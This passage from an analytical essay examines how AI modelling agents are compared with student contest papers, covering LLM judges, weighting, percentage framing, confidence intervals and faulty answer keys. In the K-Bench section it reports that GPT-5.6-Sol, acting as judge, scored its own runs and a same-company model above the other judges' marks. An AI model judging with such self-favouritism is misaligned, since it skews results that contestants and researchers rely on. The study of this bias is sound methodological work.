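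Readers put ModelingAgent first in 11 of the 24 rankings, the human solution in ten and the tool agent in three. Qian and colleagues call it remarkable that their agent came first more often than the human solution, but the difference is a single ranking. Even if ModelingAgent also beat the human solution in all three rankings that the tool agent won, it would be ahead in only 14 of the 24. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

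The volunteers and the automatic judge also reached different conclusions. GPT-4o, as ModelingJudge, gave the human reports 84.63 and this version of ModelingAgent 73.08. This may be partly because the volunteers compared write-ups of the modelling, whereas GPT-4o marked whole reports. Nearly half of the 11.55-point gap between GPT-4o's scores comes from structure and completeness, which are hard to judge from part of a report.

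In a separate ranking, the volunteers compared ModelingAgent's solutions using seven different backbones.

| Backbone | GPT-4o's average mark | First places out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 82.42 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.92 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.05 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.08 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.45 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 59.45 | 0 |

Qian and colleagues cite these results as evidence that their automatic judge matches human preferences. QwQ-32B did well on both measures, and the two lowest-scoring models never came first. But DeepSeek-Chat, the model the judge scored highest, came first only once. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with seven models.

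Finally, the volunteers saw solutions from the same four sources and tried to pick the one that a human team had written. They were wrong more than half the time, and Qian and colleagues say that the agent's solutions are often indistinguishable from those of human experts. But guessing among four solutions would be wrong 75% of the time, so unless the volunteers' error rate was close to that, they could partly tell which solution was human. If 13 of 24 answers were wrong, for example, 11 were right, compared with about six expected from guessing.

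Even if the volunteers could not tell AI solutions from human ones, that would not show that the solutions were equally good. The volunteers were judging who wrote a solution, and a report with invented data can read just like one with real data. Readers might also tell apart two solutions whose modelling is equally good, for example by noticing spelling mistakes in the student paper.

Showing equal quality requires readers who compare quality directly and have more than ten minutes to check the work. It also requires enough readers to rule out a difference that would matter. With 24 independent rankings, the margin of error around an even split is about 20 percentage points, and halving it would take about 100 rankings.

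### Three judges from rival companies

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, studied language-model judges in more detail, though not on contest problems. They work for K-Dense, a company that runs a research agent for scientists, and used 178 requests from its users, many with files attached. Nine models attempted every request, producing 1,602 runs. GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, then scored each run on eight qualities and gave it an overall mark out of 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

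The researchers removed model and company names from everything the judges saw, and withheld the price per token because it can identify a company. Unlike the automatic judges on the modelling benchmarks, each judge could open the files a run had produced. The judges opened four files each on average.

The judges largely agreed on rankings. Across individual runs, the average rank correlation between two judges was 0.83. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.955 for their rankings of the nine models. That figure is high partly because each model's average covers 178 tasks and the models differ widely in quality. Judges could agree this well overall and still disagree about two entrants of similar quality, such as an agent and a prize-winning student team that perform about equally well.

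The judges agreed less on how high the marks should be. GPT-5.6-Sol's marks averaged 5.37, Grok 4.5's 6.24 and Qwen3.8-Max's 6.38. Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max each gave two models an average above 8, while GPT-5.6-Sol gave none, so the number of models that count as producing acceptable work depends on the judge. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat the ranking of the systems as reproducible, except at the top, but the level of the marks as specific to the panel.

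Two of the judges were also contestants, so the researchers could measure self-preference. For each of these two models, the researchers calculated the gap between the marks it gave itself and the marks it gave the other models. They then subtracted the gap between the same models in the other judges' marks. This removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and of the model's quality, as measured by the other judges' marks.

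GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own runs an average score of 7.90, about 0.2 points below the other two judges' average. It scored the other eight models about 1.03 points lower than those judges did. The difference, 0.83 points, is its self-preference. Grok 4.5's self-preference was only 0.11 points.

An effect of that size can decide a close contest. GPT-5.6-Sol, which was also one of the three judges, finished 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 in the combined marks, but the other two judges both put Opus 5 first. GPT-5.6-Sol gave Opus 5 only 6.40, against 8.15 and 8.29 from the others. It also ranked GPT-5.6-Luna, from the same company, second out of nine, while the other judges ranked it fourth.

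This may be favouritism, since hiding names does not hide a writing style, but GPT-5.6-Sol may also value qualities that its own work really has, such as caution about claims. The marks alone cannot separate these explanations. Brueckner and colleagues suggest excluding contestants from the panel in a future edition, which would remove the direct conflict of interest.

In both the MM-Agent and ModelingAgent studies, GPT-4o was the automatic judge and one of the backbone models, but it did not rank its own version of the agent first in either. MM-Agent scored higher with DeepSeek-R1 than with GPT-4o, and ModelingAgent with GPT-4o came fourth of seven. These results are reassuring about the rankings of backbones, but they provide little evidence that the comparison with students is fair, because GPT-4o may favour writing by language models in general.

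### Length, style and close comparisons

Brueckner and colleagues cite 2024 research that found language-model judges measurably biased towards longer answers, certain styles and answers in a particular position. Their own results are less direct evidence of a style bias. Their judges agreed most closely on communication, where their marks differed by 0.59 points on average, and least on scientific accuracy, where they differed by 1.47. A judge can assess clarity from the text, but has to know the subject to assess accuracy.

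The judges did not simply give well-written work high marks for everything. Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. Brueckner and colleagues conclude from such gaps that scoring only the prose would rank the models in nearly the wrong order.

Their own averages contradict this. Ranking the models by communication gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that two neighbouring models swap places. The rank correlation is 0.98 between communication and accuracy, and 0.88 between communication and the quality of the files. Better models may both write and reason better, or good writing may have raised the judges' marks for accuracy, and an observational comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

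Some evidence suggests that the judges don't simply reward volume. Runs that left one or two files averaged 6.87, and those that left 11 or more averaged 6.64. But the number of files doesn't measure the length of a report, so judges that don't reward extra files may still reward longer reports.

The postgraduate study's flawed report on oedema suggests more clearly that style can raise a report's marks. It scored 10 out of 10 for results and bias under the general rubric, despite its missing outputs. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute its high marks to its precise formulas, explicit assumptions and resemblance to a polished scientific paper.

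Asking judges to compare two pieces of work, instead of marking each separately, can reveal differences between work that receives similar marks. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Action*, where 15 language models had to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence. The models' marks on a five-point scale differed by less than one point, but their win rates in direct comparisons ranged from about 9% to 71%.

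The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, to reduce the effect of position. A judge that slightly favours whichever answer comes first will give the same model 0.75 of a win in one order and 0.25 in the other, which averages to a tie. Researchers could compare an agent's report with a student paper in the same way, but swapping the order would not remove a preference for length. Clear separation between systems is also not evidence that the judgments are valid, because a judge that always chose the longer report would separate them very clearly.

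Direct tests of how length and style affect a report's mark are easy to design. Researchers could add five pages of repetition to a report, or rewrite a student paper in an agent's style without changing its mathematics, and see whether the mark changes. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues report such a test.

### Repeated runs and larger panels

A language-model judge may give the same report different marks on different readings, just as an agent's reports vary from run to run. Brueckner and colleagues ran each model once per task and had each judge score each run once, so they cannot estimate either kind of variation. The confidence intervals in K-Bench account only for the choice of tasks.

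If the variation is random, its contribution to the uncertainty in an agent's average is roughly

standard error = √[(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ⱼ² / *m*) / (*P* × *N*)]

where *P* is the number of problems, *N* is the number of runs per problem, *m* is the number of times the judge reads each report, *σ*ₐ is the variation in quality between runs and *σ*ⱼ is the variation between readings. Suppose *σ*ₐ is 0.4 points and *σ*ⱼ is 0.3. On 32 problems, one run and one reading give a standard error of 0.09. Reading each report three times reduces it to 0.08, while running the agent three times and reading each report once reduces it to 0.05. Extra runs are more useful here because they average out both kinds of variation.

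On the six or so problems from 2025, a single run and reading would give a standard error of 0.20, more than half the GPT-4o agent's lead of 0.36 over the human papers. On all 32 problems, random variation of this size could hardly explain a lead of half a point. A consistent bias could explain it, and repeating the runs and readings would not reduce that bias.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. ModelingJudge's four experts are all GPT-4o with different instructions. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.8, averaging all four reduces the error variance by only 15%, compared with 52% if the correlation is 0.3. Using models from different companies is a sensible way to reduce shared errors, though companies may train their models on much of the same text.

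K-Bench also shows a problem with majority votes. Each judge decided whether a run would fully satisfy the person who requested it. In 335 cases two judges accepted the run and one rejected it, and the one was GPT-5.6-Sol in 311 of them. The other two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.5, usually agreed, so the majority largely reflected their shared standard. They may have been right, but outvoting a stricter judge does not show that they were.

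Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to better checks. Brueckner and colleagues spent $997 on 4,806 assessments, or about 21 cents each, even though the judges opened files. At that price, three judges could each read 32 reports three times for about $60.

### Testing judges on known faults

No human scored any of the K-Bench runs, so the agreement among its judges is evidence only that they score consistently. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that a panel can agree closely and still be wrong about what a scientist would accept. Human graders are a better reference only if they would notice a serious error in the time they have.

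Researchers could test for that by copying reports that specialists have checked and introducing one serious error into each copy, such as a wrong sign in a key equation, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A valid judge should score the faulty copies substantially lower than the originals. A second set of copies, with better formatting but the same mathematics, would show how much the judge rewards appearance.

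One test of a judge is to have it score two versions of the same report on the dragon-dance problem, one with the correct final speed and one with the winning paper's mistake. Human graders should take the same test, since the contest's judges gave that paper a top award despite its mistake.

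## How scores become a claim about humans

Even a judge that passed these tests would only mark individual reports. To claim that an agent beat human experts, researchers must average the marks over criteria and problems, choose which version of the agent to compare, and express the difference as a number. In the MM-Agent and ModelingAgent studies, these steps affect the result as much as the marks do. MM-Agent's published lead comes from a different version of the agent than the one in the headline, and ModelingAgent's deficit becomes a lead if two of its six marks are left out.

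### Rebuilding the 11.88%

Liu and colleagues got their 11.88% by comparing MM-Agent's average score of 8.85 with the student papers' average of 7.91. The 8.85 is probably a misprint, because the GPT-4o version's four marks average 8.47. MM-Agent with DeepSeek-R1 does average 8.85.

The mistake is unlikely to be in one of the four marks, because a single mark would have to be about 1.5 points higher to bring the average up to 8.85. The marks for problem analysis and practicality are too close to 10 for that, and the other two are almost the same as the agent's marks on the 2025 problems (7.21 and 8.43). Of the 22 averages in the table, 20 match their components. The only other mismatch is a small one in Agent Laboratory's 2025 average with GPT-4o, which should be 7.06, not 7.13. Most likely, someone copied the DeepSeek-R1 average into the GPT-4o row.

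| Backbone | Problems | MM-Agent | Student papers | Lead in points | Lead in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2021–2024 | 8.47 | 7.91 | 0.56 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 8.38 | 8.02 | 0.36 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2021–2024 | 8.85 | 7.91 | 0.94 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 8.92 | 8.02 | 0.90 | 11% |

The claim of nearly 12% is therefore right for DeepSeek-R1 but not for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues still present 11.88% alongside GPT-4o's running time and cost in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

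All of these leads also depend on GPT-4o as the judge, because the human graders' published marks cover only the agents.

### Why the percentage is misleading

A percentage lead makes sense only if zero on the scale means "none". For example, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. MM-Bench's marks have the same problem because the lowest possible mark is 1. Subtracting 1 from both averages raises the lead from 11.88% to 13.6%, even though the reports are the same.

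Measuring from the top of the scale changes the percentage much more. The student papers fall 2.09 points short of full marks, and MM-Agent with GPT-4o falls 1.53 short. The same result could therefore be reported as a 7% higher score, an 8% higher score counted from the scale's minimum, or 27% fewer lost points.

The difference in points is less misleading, but it still assumes that every step on the scale represents the same improvement. GPT-4o's instructions describe the scale in two-point bands. For example, a report's assumptions are "reasonable" at 7–8 and "very reasonable" at 9–10. Nobody has shown that moving from 6 to 7 is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9.

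Under the instructions, each of the four qualities receives two marks. If all eight marks count equally, a lead of 0.56 is equivalent to one extra point on four or five of them. That difference is modest but noticeable, and easier to picture than 7%. The number of problems on which the agent's report scored higher than the student paper would be more useful still, because counting them doesn't require a scale with a true zero or equal steps. Liu and colleagues do not report that number.

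### Where MM-Agent's lead comes from

The results differ greatly between the older problems and those from 2025, which can't be seen from the averages. The table shows the marks for MM-Agent with GPT-4o and for the student papers.

| Quality | Students, 2021–2024 | Agent, 2021–2024 | Agent's lead | Students, 2025 | Agent, 2025 | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem analysis | 9.04 | 9.15 | +0.11 | 9.25 | 8.86 | −0.39 |
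| Modelling rigour | 6.20 | 7.28 | +1.08 | 7.42 | 7.21 | −0.21 |
| Practicality | 8.79 | 9.00 | +0.21 | 8.92 | 9.00 | +0.08 |
| Results and bias | 7.62 | 8.44 | +0.82 | 6.50 | 8.43 | +1.93 |

On the older problems, about half of the agent's lead came from modelling rigour. On the 2025 problems, the students did better on rigour and problem analysis, and almost all of the agent's lead came from the mark for results and bias. Without that mark, the students would have led by 8.53 to 8.36.

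MM-Agent's instructions require it to discuss bias, so the GPT-4o version's lead over the students in 2025 is weak evidence of better modelling. The DeepSeek-R1 version provides stronger evidence because it scored higher than the students on all four qualities in both periods. Even without the score for results and bias, it would have led by about half a point in 2025.

Liu and colleagues describe the results for the two periods as strongly consistent. That is true of MM-Agent, whose marks for rigour and for results and bias barely changed with either backbone. But the students' mark for rigour rose by 1.22 points and their mark for results and bias fell by 1.12. These changes nearly cancel out, so the students' overall average looks stable.

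Student papers probably vary more because different teams write them, while an agent follows the same outline every time. Changes this large suggest that the human averages, at least for individual qualities, come from too few papers to be precise.

### When adapted agents match the students

DS-Agent, the adapted data-science agent, scored 7.86 with GPT-4o on the older problems, 0.05 points below the students. All three adapted agents beat the students on modelling rigour on those problems, with marks of 7.08, 6.80 and 6.35 against 6.20, but none did on the 2025 problems.

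One possible explanation is that agents built on GPT-4o for other purposes were about as good at modelling as prize-winning students. The other is that the rubric cannot distinguish between their work. Liu, Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for the second. They generated their postgraduate-contest reports with MM-Agent's framework, translating its instructions into Chinese and using newer language models. The averages for DS-Agent and the students both fall within the narrow range of about 6.5 to 8.5 where most of these reports scored under general criteria.

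Under the researchers' more specific criteria, the AI systems scored only about 4 to 6 for developing assumptions, building the model and solving it, and typically 2 to 3 for code and validating results. So unfinished work can still score near 8 on the general rubric. Nobody has scored the students' papers against the specific criteria, so these results do not show that the students' work was better.

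A direct test would be to score papers that won no prize. If they also averaged about 7.9 on MM-Bench, DS-Agent's near tie with the prize-winners would be weak evidence of its ability. Qian and colleagues tried a small version of this test with their own judge, which helps in interpreting ModelingAgent's results.

### ModelingAgent's small deficit

Qian and colleagues gave their agent and the award-winning human reports six scores each, all out of 100. The agent scored highest with DeepSeek-Chat as its underlying model.

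| Mark | Human reports | Best agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 96.30 | 88.75 | −7.55 |
| Completeness | 98.83 | 87.95 | −10.88 |
| Modelling | 80.32 | 92.11 | +11.79 |
| Data | 76.36 | 76.18 | −0.18 |
| Analysis | 85.31 | 74.86 | −10.45 |
| Innovativeness | 70.65 | 74.65 | +4.00 |
| Average | 84.63 | 82.42 | −2.21 |

The best agent therefore scored 2.21 points, or 2.6%, below the human reports. Qian and colleagues describe the gap as around 10% and link it to structure, completeness and depth of analysis. They may mean the agent's average deficit on those three marks, which is 9.6 points, or the average deficit across all seven backbones, which is 11.1 points. Either way, "around 10%" makes the best agent sound much further behind than it was overall.

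The result also depends on how the marks are weighted. Qian and colleagues count all six marks equally, but they describe the rubric as having three main dimensions: structure, completeness and solution quality, which covers the other four marks. Counting the three dimensions equally, or leaving some marks out, would give a different result.

| Weighting | Human reports | Best agent | Who leads |
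|---|---|---|---|
| Three main dimensions equally | 91.10 | 85.38 | Humans by 5.7 |
| All six marks equally | 84.63 | 82.42 | Humans by 2.2 |
| Five marks, without structure | 82.29 | 81.15 | Humans by 1.1 |
| Four quality marks only | 78.16 | 79.45 | Agent by 1.3 |

If structure and completeness share a weight *w*, and the four quality marks share the rest equally, the human lead is

9.2*w* − 1.3(1 − *w*)

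The humans lead whenever *w* is more than about 12%, and under equal weights *w* is 33%. The agent's lead on quality comes mainly from its modelling mark, where it is far ahead. It is far behind on analysis, so giving analysis more weight would remove that lead too.

Qian and colleagues chose equal weights because the contests do not publish any, and they argue that a simple average is transparent and easy to reproduce. This is reasonable, but the choice isn't neutral. The volunteers who ranked the reports seem to have used different weights. According to Qian and colleagues, the volunteers cared more about data and innovativeness, and over 60% raised the concern that language models invent things. On the marks for data and innovativeness alone, the best agent would lead by 75.4 to 73.5.

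Ignoring completeness entirely would be hard to justify, because a contest problem is a list of requirements and COMAP's description of a Meritorious paper includes meeting all of them. A client who asked for a model and a plan would also care if the plan were missing. Structure is easier to leave out of a claim about modelling ability, but the human teams would still score higher without it.

The small test mentioned above is a reason to give the marks for structure and completeness less weight. Qian and colleagues compared award-winning student papers with non-winning ones on five problems. The winners scored 8% higher on average. The difference was about 10% for innovativeness and for the marks that cover modelling, data and analysis, but only minor for structure and completeness. These are two of the marks on which students most clearly beat the agent, yet they hardly separate winning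 students from the rest, perhaps because nearly any serious student team can answer every part of a problem in a well-organised paper.

The test also gives a rough idea of how large a 2.21-point gap is. If the 8% difference held across the whole benchmark, papers without an award would average about 78. The best agent, at 82.42, would then be about two-thirds of the way from those papers to the award-winners. ModelingAgent with QwQ-32B or Qwen2.5-72B would score about the same as the papers without an award, and the GPT-4o version, at 73.08, would score below them. Five problems are too few to make this estimate reliable, but the comparison is more informative than the percentage.

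### How uncertain the gaps are

Neither study gives a confidence interval for its comparison with students or publishes the scores for each problem. The best way to calculate an interval is to compare the agent and the students on the same problems. If the agent scores *a*ᵢ on problem *i* and the student paper scores *h*ᵢ, the difference is *d*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ, and the average difference over *P* problems has a standard error of

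*s*_d / √*P*

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing the scores helps because some problems are harder for everybody. Suppose an agent scores 9.0, 7.5 and 8.2 on three problems and the student papers score 8.5, 7.0 and 7.6. Both sets of scores vary a lot, but the differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent's lead is clear.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation *r* between the two sets of scores:

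*s*_d² = *s*ₐ² + *s*ₕ² − 2*r* *s*ₐ*s*ₕ

If both standard deviations are 0.5, as assumed earlier for MM-Bench, and *r* is 0.5, then *s*_d is also 0.5. With the likely split of 26 older problems and six from 2025, the 95% confidence intervals for MM-Agent's lead would be roughly as follows.

| Backbone | Problems | Lead | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2021–2024 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.76 |
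| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2021–2024 | 0.94 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.90 | 0.37 to 1.42 |

On these assumptions, the GPT-4o agent's lead on the older problems is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead on the 2025 problems could easily be. This uncertainty matters more than the small number of 2025 problems suggests, because they are the only ones whose solutions the models could not have seen in training.

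ModelingAgent's deficit is less certain. Even with a human report for each of the 68 problems, the interval would include zero if *s*_d were more than about 9 points, which is quite plausible on a 100-point scale. Qian and colleagues probably had fewer human reports, in which case the two averages cover different problems and pairing cannot fully remove differences in difficulty. The agent is also the best of seven versions, chosen after the scoring, so part of its advantage over the other versions may be luck.

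With one report and one reading per problem, random variation between runs and readings makes the paired differences vary more, so a paired interval already accounts for it. The interval does not account for a consistent bias in the judge or for unusually weak student papers.

In *Sci-Mind*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer agent on MM-Bench. One role in the agent proposes mathematical models, and another checks whether the data can support them. The researchers evaluated each problem three times and reported standard deviations with the averages. This is better than a single evaluation, but repeating the same problems does not show how much the average would change with different ones. A reader needs to know that to judge whether an agent would beat students in next year's contest.

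### Why the two headlines disagree

The results for GPT-4o are the easiest to compare because both studies report scores for GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o inside their agent, and student papers. The table gives the differences as a percentage of each scale's range, which is nine points for MM-Bench (on the 2021–2024 problems) and 100 for ModelingBench.

| Difference | MM-Bench | ModelingBench |
|---|---|---|
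| GPT-4o alone, compared with students | −18% | −34% |
| Gain from adding the agent framework | +24% | +22% |
| GPT-4o agent, compared with students | +6% | −12% |

The two agent frameworks raised GPT-4o's score by similar amounts. The headline claims are opposite mainly because GPT-4o on its own started nearly twice as far behind the students on ModelingBench as on the other benchmark. The scales differ, so similar percentage gains do not prove that the frameworks are equally good. But they suggest that the disagreement comes largely from the problems, the student papers or the marking, rather than from the agents.

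The weights cannot explain this disagreement. ModelingAgent with GPT-4o trailed the human reports on five of the six marks and led by only 0.25 points on the sixth, innovativeness. The humans would lead unless the weighting relied almost entirely on innovativeness. The emphasis on completeness is also not the main reason GPT-4o on its own scored so badly, because its deficit was slightly larger on the four quality marks than on structure and completeness.

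The marking instructions are a more likely cause. ModelingJudge requires evidence for every quality mark above zero, which probably lowers the score of a language model that writes a report without data or code, whereas on MM-Bench GPT-4o alone scores almost the same as the students for practicality. Stronger student papers could also have widened the gap on ModelingBench, but neither study describes its student papers well enough to tell.

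With stronger backbones, the studies' results are closer than their headlines imply. MM-Agent with DeepSeek-R1 was 12% ahead of the students, and ModelingAgent with DeepSeek-Chat was 2.6% behind. A change of weights could reverse the second result, as the earlier table shows. The researchers' choice of which version to emphasise adds to the contrast, since one headline attributes DeepSeek-R1's score to GPT-4o and the other overstates the best agent's deficit.

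Researchers could find the cause by scoring the same work under both rubrics. MM-Bench draws on all the MCM and ICM problems from 2000 to 2025, so it should include the 44 that ModelingBench took from those contests. Both agents could attempt the original versions of these problems with the same backbone model, and both judges could score their reports alongside the same student papers. If MM-Agent beat the students under its own rubric but lost to them under ModelingJudge, the cause would be the marking. The difference would come from the agents if each one kept its position relative to the students under both rubrics.

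## Checking the numerical answers

Both of those comparisons rely on GPT-4o to judge a written report. In TB-MathModel, agents instead enter their final numbers in a file. A program compares these with the numbers in Outstanding papers and checks whether they stay within the limits set in the problem, so the quality of the writing doesn't affect the score. But the comparison can only measure how close an agent's answers are to those of the prize-winning teams, and those teams often disagree and sometimes make mistakes.

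### From an answer file to a score

The agent saves its results as JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a named field. For the dragon-dance problem, the scored values are the highest safe speed for the head and the largest ratio between any handle's speed and the head's. Wu and colleagues do not tell the agent which fields they will score. A strict format can cause a good answer to be missed. In two cases, the file name had a hyphen where the instructions required an underscore, so the software did not find the file, and the researchers had to rerun the saved scripts to recover the results.

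Each problem has two to six scored values, with 60 across all problems. For each value, the researchers decide whether higher is better, lower is better, closest to the reference is best, or only an exact match counts. Where higher or lower is better, an agent that equals or beats the reference gets full credit. For example, if a winning team's plan costs 100, an agent's plan that costs 90 gets full credit, while one that costs 110 loses points. A score based only on distance from the reference would rate those two plans equally. Wu and colleagues describe the rule in words but do not give the formula for how quickly credit falls as an answer gets worse.

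Impossible values, such as a correlation above 1, earn no points. The scorer ignores two values because their units are arbitrary. In a problem about lampreys, for example, some winning papers reported an index of host fish of around 1,080, while agents reported it on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out such values raised every agent's overall score, in one case by 2.62 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring agents in the ranking.

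The program then compares the agent with each Outstanding paper in turn. If *n* papers give at least one scored value, the score of agent *m* on problem *t* is

score(*m*, *t*) = (1/*n*) Σₚ *R*(*m*, *S*ₚ)

Here *S*ₚ is the set of values that paper *p* gives, and *R* is the agent's weighted average credit on those values, measured against that paper. Suppose a problem has two scored values, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Against one paper the agent earns credits of 1 and 0.5, so *R* = 0.8. Against another it earns 0.4 and 1, so *R* = 0.64. A third paper gives only the first value, and the agent earns 0.9, so *R* = 0.9. The agent's score on the problem is the average of these three *R* values, or 78%. The overall score is the average over all 18 problems, and a missing file counts as 0.

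Averaging over the winning papers stops one team's choices from becoming the official answer, but it may also make a score of 100% impossible. If two winning papers give incompatible answers, an agent that exactly reproduces one will lose credit against the other. Scoring each agent against its closest paper would accept any winning team's answer, whereas averaging favours the answer most of the winners gave.

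### Limits an answer must obey

An answer can be close to the winners' and still break the problem's limits, so feasibility has to be checked separately. For example, one 2023 CUMCM problem asks for the design of a field of mirrors that reflect sunlight onto a tower. The field must have a rated power of at least 60 megawatts, and the mirrors must stand between 2 and 6 metres above the ground. A field too small to reach 60 megawatts might still have an excellent output per square metre of mirror. The agent gets 0 for the whole problem if its answer breaks any of the limits.

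Across all the agents, Wu and colleagues rejected seven answers in this way. Four were for the mirror field, where the power or a mirror's height was too low. One was a smoke-screen plan that failed when the researchers recalculated what the smoke would cover.

Most checks are less thorough than that recalculation, because they use only the numbers in the file. They can confirm that a rate lies between 0 and 1, that a peak is no lower than the average, or that the parts of a total add up. An agent that writes "60 megawatts" for a field that would produce 45 can therefore pass. The researchers acknowledge that these checks cover ranges and consistency, and that determining what a field would produce requires an independent calculation.

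They also wrote the checks as 624 statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. To avoid rounding problems, they converted decimals to whole numbers, so the claim that a rate of 0.043 is valid becomes 0 ≤ 43 ≤ 1,000. They then introduced ten errors, one at a time, and Lean rejected all ten. The proofs protect against bugs in the checking program but add no knowledge of the physics. The total also doesn't indicate how thorough the checks are, because 302 statements are for the lamprey problem and only three are for the dragon dance.

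The rules can be wrong or too weak. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, describes a more demanding test in which the researchers ran each feasibility checker on every reference solution and investigated any violation. Some violations came from an incorrect constraint in the checker, and others from a constraint the reference solution had left out. Fifteen PhD researchers then spent three weeks comparing the problems, solutions and checkers with the original publications, and found some checks that were incomplete or tested nothing. Problems needed two to three rounds of repair on average.

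### A small lead on 18 problems

The table gives the four highest overall scores, with the standard deviation across three runs, and the averages for the two contests.

| Agent's backbone | Overall score | CUMCM | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58% ± 2.93 | 82.9% | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.11% ± 1.33 | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.81% ± 1.25 | 77.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75% ± 1.55 | 79.6% | 39.8% |

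GPT-6 Astra leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 4.8 points, but its score varies so much from run to run that a standard test does not rule out chance (*p* ≈ 0.09). Fable leads DeepSeek by only 3.3 points, but the evidence for its lead is stronger (*p* ≈ 0.04) because its score varies less.

It is much less certain that these leads would carry over to other contest problems. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than DeepSeek on eight problems, lower on five and the same on five. If the 18 problems were a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval for its lead would run from about 4 points behind to 13 points ahead.

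The gap between the two contests is far larger than any gap between these agents. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the problems, because CUMCM problems tend to have well-defined final numbers, while MCM problems are more open and their reference answers are easier to dispute. They also find that many low scores come from differences in scale or scope. In a problem about land use in Kenya's Maasai Mara, the reference paper divided the region into a 6 × 6 grid, whereas agents used hundreds of cells, so any count of cells would differ greatly even if the land-use plans were alike.

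This explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that agents are worse at open-ended modelling. The simpler one is probably right if the winning papers' answers agree with one another about as well on MCM problems as on CUMCM problems. If their answers agree much less on MCM problems, human teams would score badly there too.

### The speed of the dragon

The dragon-dance problem shows how a winning paper can be wrong and still pass a consistency check. The dragon winds inwards along a spiral, makes a U-turn and winds out again. When the head moves at a constant speed *v*, a handle further back may have to move faster to keep up. Its speed is *v* multiplied by a ratio that depends only on where the dragon is. To keep every handle at or below 2 metres per second, the head can therefore go no faster than

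*v* = 2 / (largest ratio at any moment)

The winning team checked the motion only at whole seconds. The largest ratio it found was 1.4222, from which it calculated a speed limit of 1.406 metres per second. The true peak is 1.6048, at 14.48 seconds, so the correct limit is 2 / 1.6048 = 1.246 metres per second. At the team's limit, the fastest handle would reach 1.406 × 1.6048 = 2.257 metres per second.

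When the faulty paper was the only reference, twelve models with the correct answer scored 49.82%, and two that repeated the paper's mistake scored 100%. Wu and colleagues found the error in an audit and changed the reference. They also set the scorer to reward closeness to 1.246 rather than a higher speed. Otherwise, an agent that gave the dangerous speed of 1.406 would have received full credit for beating the reference.

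They credit the discovery to their rule that the head's speed times the largest ratio must equal 2, and use the case to argue for feasibility checks. But the team's two numbers satisfy that rule, since 1.4063 × 1.4222 = 2.000. The rule fails only when someone replaces the team's ratio with the true one. Catching this kind of error requires recalculating the dragon's motion with smaller time steps around the peak.

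Wrong reference answers are common even in simpler benchmarks. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) examined collections of optimisation word problems, most of them much easier than contest problems. In all but one collection, more than 15% of the problems had errors in the statement, data or answer, and in IndustryOR 54% did. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that specialists reviewed IndustryOR for a month and found errors in 50% of its problems.

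*ASTOR* (2026) reran the solvers on 16 problems that another dataset had marked as solved but listed without an answer. At least seven were impossible, including one that required more advertising than the budget could buy. If specialists find this many errors in problems with a single answer, even an award-winning paper that students wrote in a few days is not a safe answer key.

### Why the right speed scores 83.4%

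GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score 83.4% on the dragon-dance problem. Wu and colleagues print the answers of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and both match the corrected reference to six decimal places. The missing 16.6 points must therefore come from other winning papers.

The researchers do not publish those papers' values, but the old score offers a clue. Against the faulty paper, the correct answer earned 49.82%. If a third of the papers made the same mistake and the other two-thirds were right, the correct answer would now score

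(2 × 100 + 49.82) / 3 = 83.3%

The agents got almost exactly this. The researchers also say they never adjust a paper's values towards the reference, so the faulty paper is probably still counted. Sampling whole seconds is an easy mistake, and several teams may well have made it.

Some teams may also have sent the dragon along a different path. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Research on State Modeling and Path Optimization of the Folk Activity*, shortened the U-turn to about 11.79 metres. The head's maximum speed on their path is 0.967 metres per second, more than a fifth below the benchmark's answer. Wang, Ni and Yu (2025), in *Kinematic Analysis and Solution to Spiral Maneuvers in "Bench Dragon"*, instead offer a geometric proof that the turn's length cannot change. They may assume a different set of permitted turns, for instance by fixing the point where the dragon leaves the spiral.

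So 1.246 is the correct speed for one path, and a team that chose another path could correctly give a different number. The scorer would mark that answer wrong. If the answer file included the path, a program could calculate the highest safe speed for that path and check the agent's answer against it.

### When winners disagree

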